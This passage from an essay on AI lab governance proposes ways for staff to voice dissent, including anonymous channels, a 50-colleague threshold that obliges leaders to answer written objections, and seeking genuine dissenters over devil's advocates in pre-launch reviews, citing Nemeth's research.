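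### Protecting people who speak

Anonymous reporting channels, and legal protections such as those in California's SB 53, help staff who already disagree to say so. They work best for disagreements about means, where an employee can show that someone broke a rule. Such a channel wouldn't have helped Coxon. By his own account, he hadn't seen the company break its word, and an investigator can't uphold a complaint that the whole strategy is mistaken.

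Staff need a different route for that kind of objection. A lab could let any employee submit a written case against a major strategic decision. If 50 colleagues privately supported the case, the lab's leaders would be committed to answering it in writing, for everyone to read. Fifty people are under 1 percent of Anthropic's staff, but more than ten times the number of serving OpenAI employees who signed "A Right to Warn". Keeping the supporters' names from managers would matter more than the exact threshold.

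The lab should also make clear that people can criticize it after they leave. An employee who knows she will have to sign an agreement forbidding such criticism may conclude that the lab doesn't want to hear it from her now either.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Assigning someone to argue against a decision seems to be the easiest remedy, since the lab doesn't have to hire anyone new. The devil's advocate doesn't risk their reputation, because everyone knows they are only doing a job, but that also seems to be why assigned dissent works less well than real dissent. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a person who really held a minority view with groups containing a devil's advocate. In some of the devil's advocate groups, the other members knew the advocate's real opinion, which either matched or contradicted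 the assigned position. In others, they didn't know it.

Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of devil's advocate. Even an advocate known to believe the assigned position helped less than someone who disagreed without being assigned to. In an earlier study, the researchers found that a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

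Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who led this work, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a person who truly believes something else stimulates other people's thinking, but that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. She also says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so a single challenger, even a mistaken one, frees others to think for themselves. An engineer who mistakenly doubts a valid test may therefore still do some good by making it easier for the next person to mention a real fault.

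This doesn't count against the role-plays in onboarding or the drills afterwards, since they are meant to give people practice in speaking up, not to produce new arguments. But before a launch, the lab should look for someone who actually disagrees. The chair of the review could ask all the participants to send their doubts privately the day before, then invite whoever has the most serious one to speak first. If nobody has any, the chair can ask one of the sceptics from another team, or an outside evaluator, to read the test results. An assigned critic is a reasonable last resort, but a lab that needs one before every launch should review whom it has been hiring.
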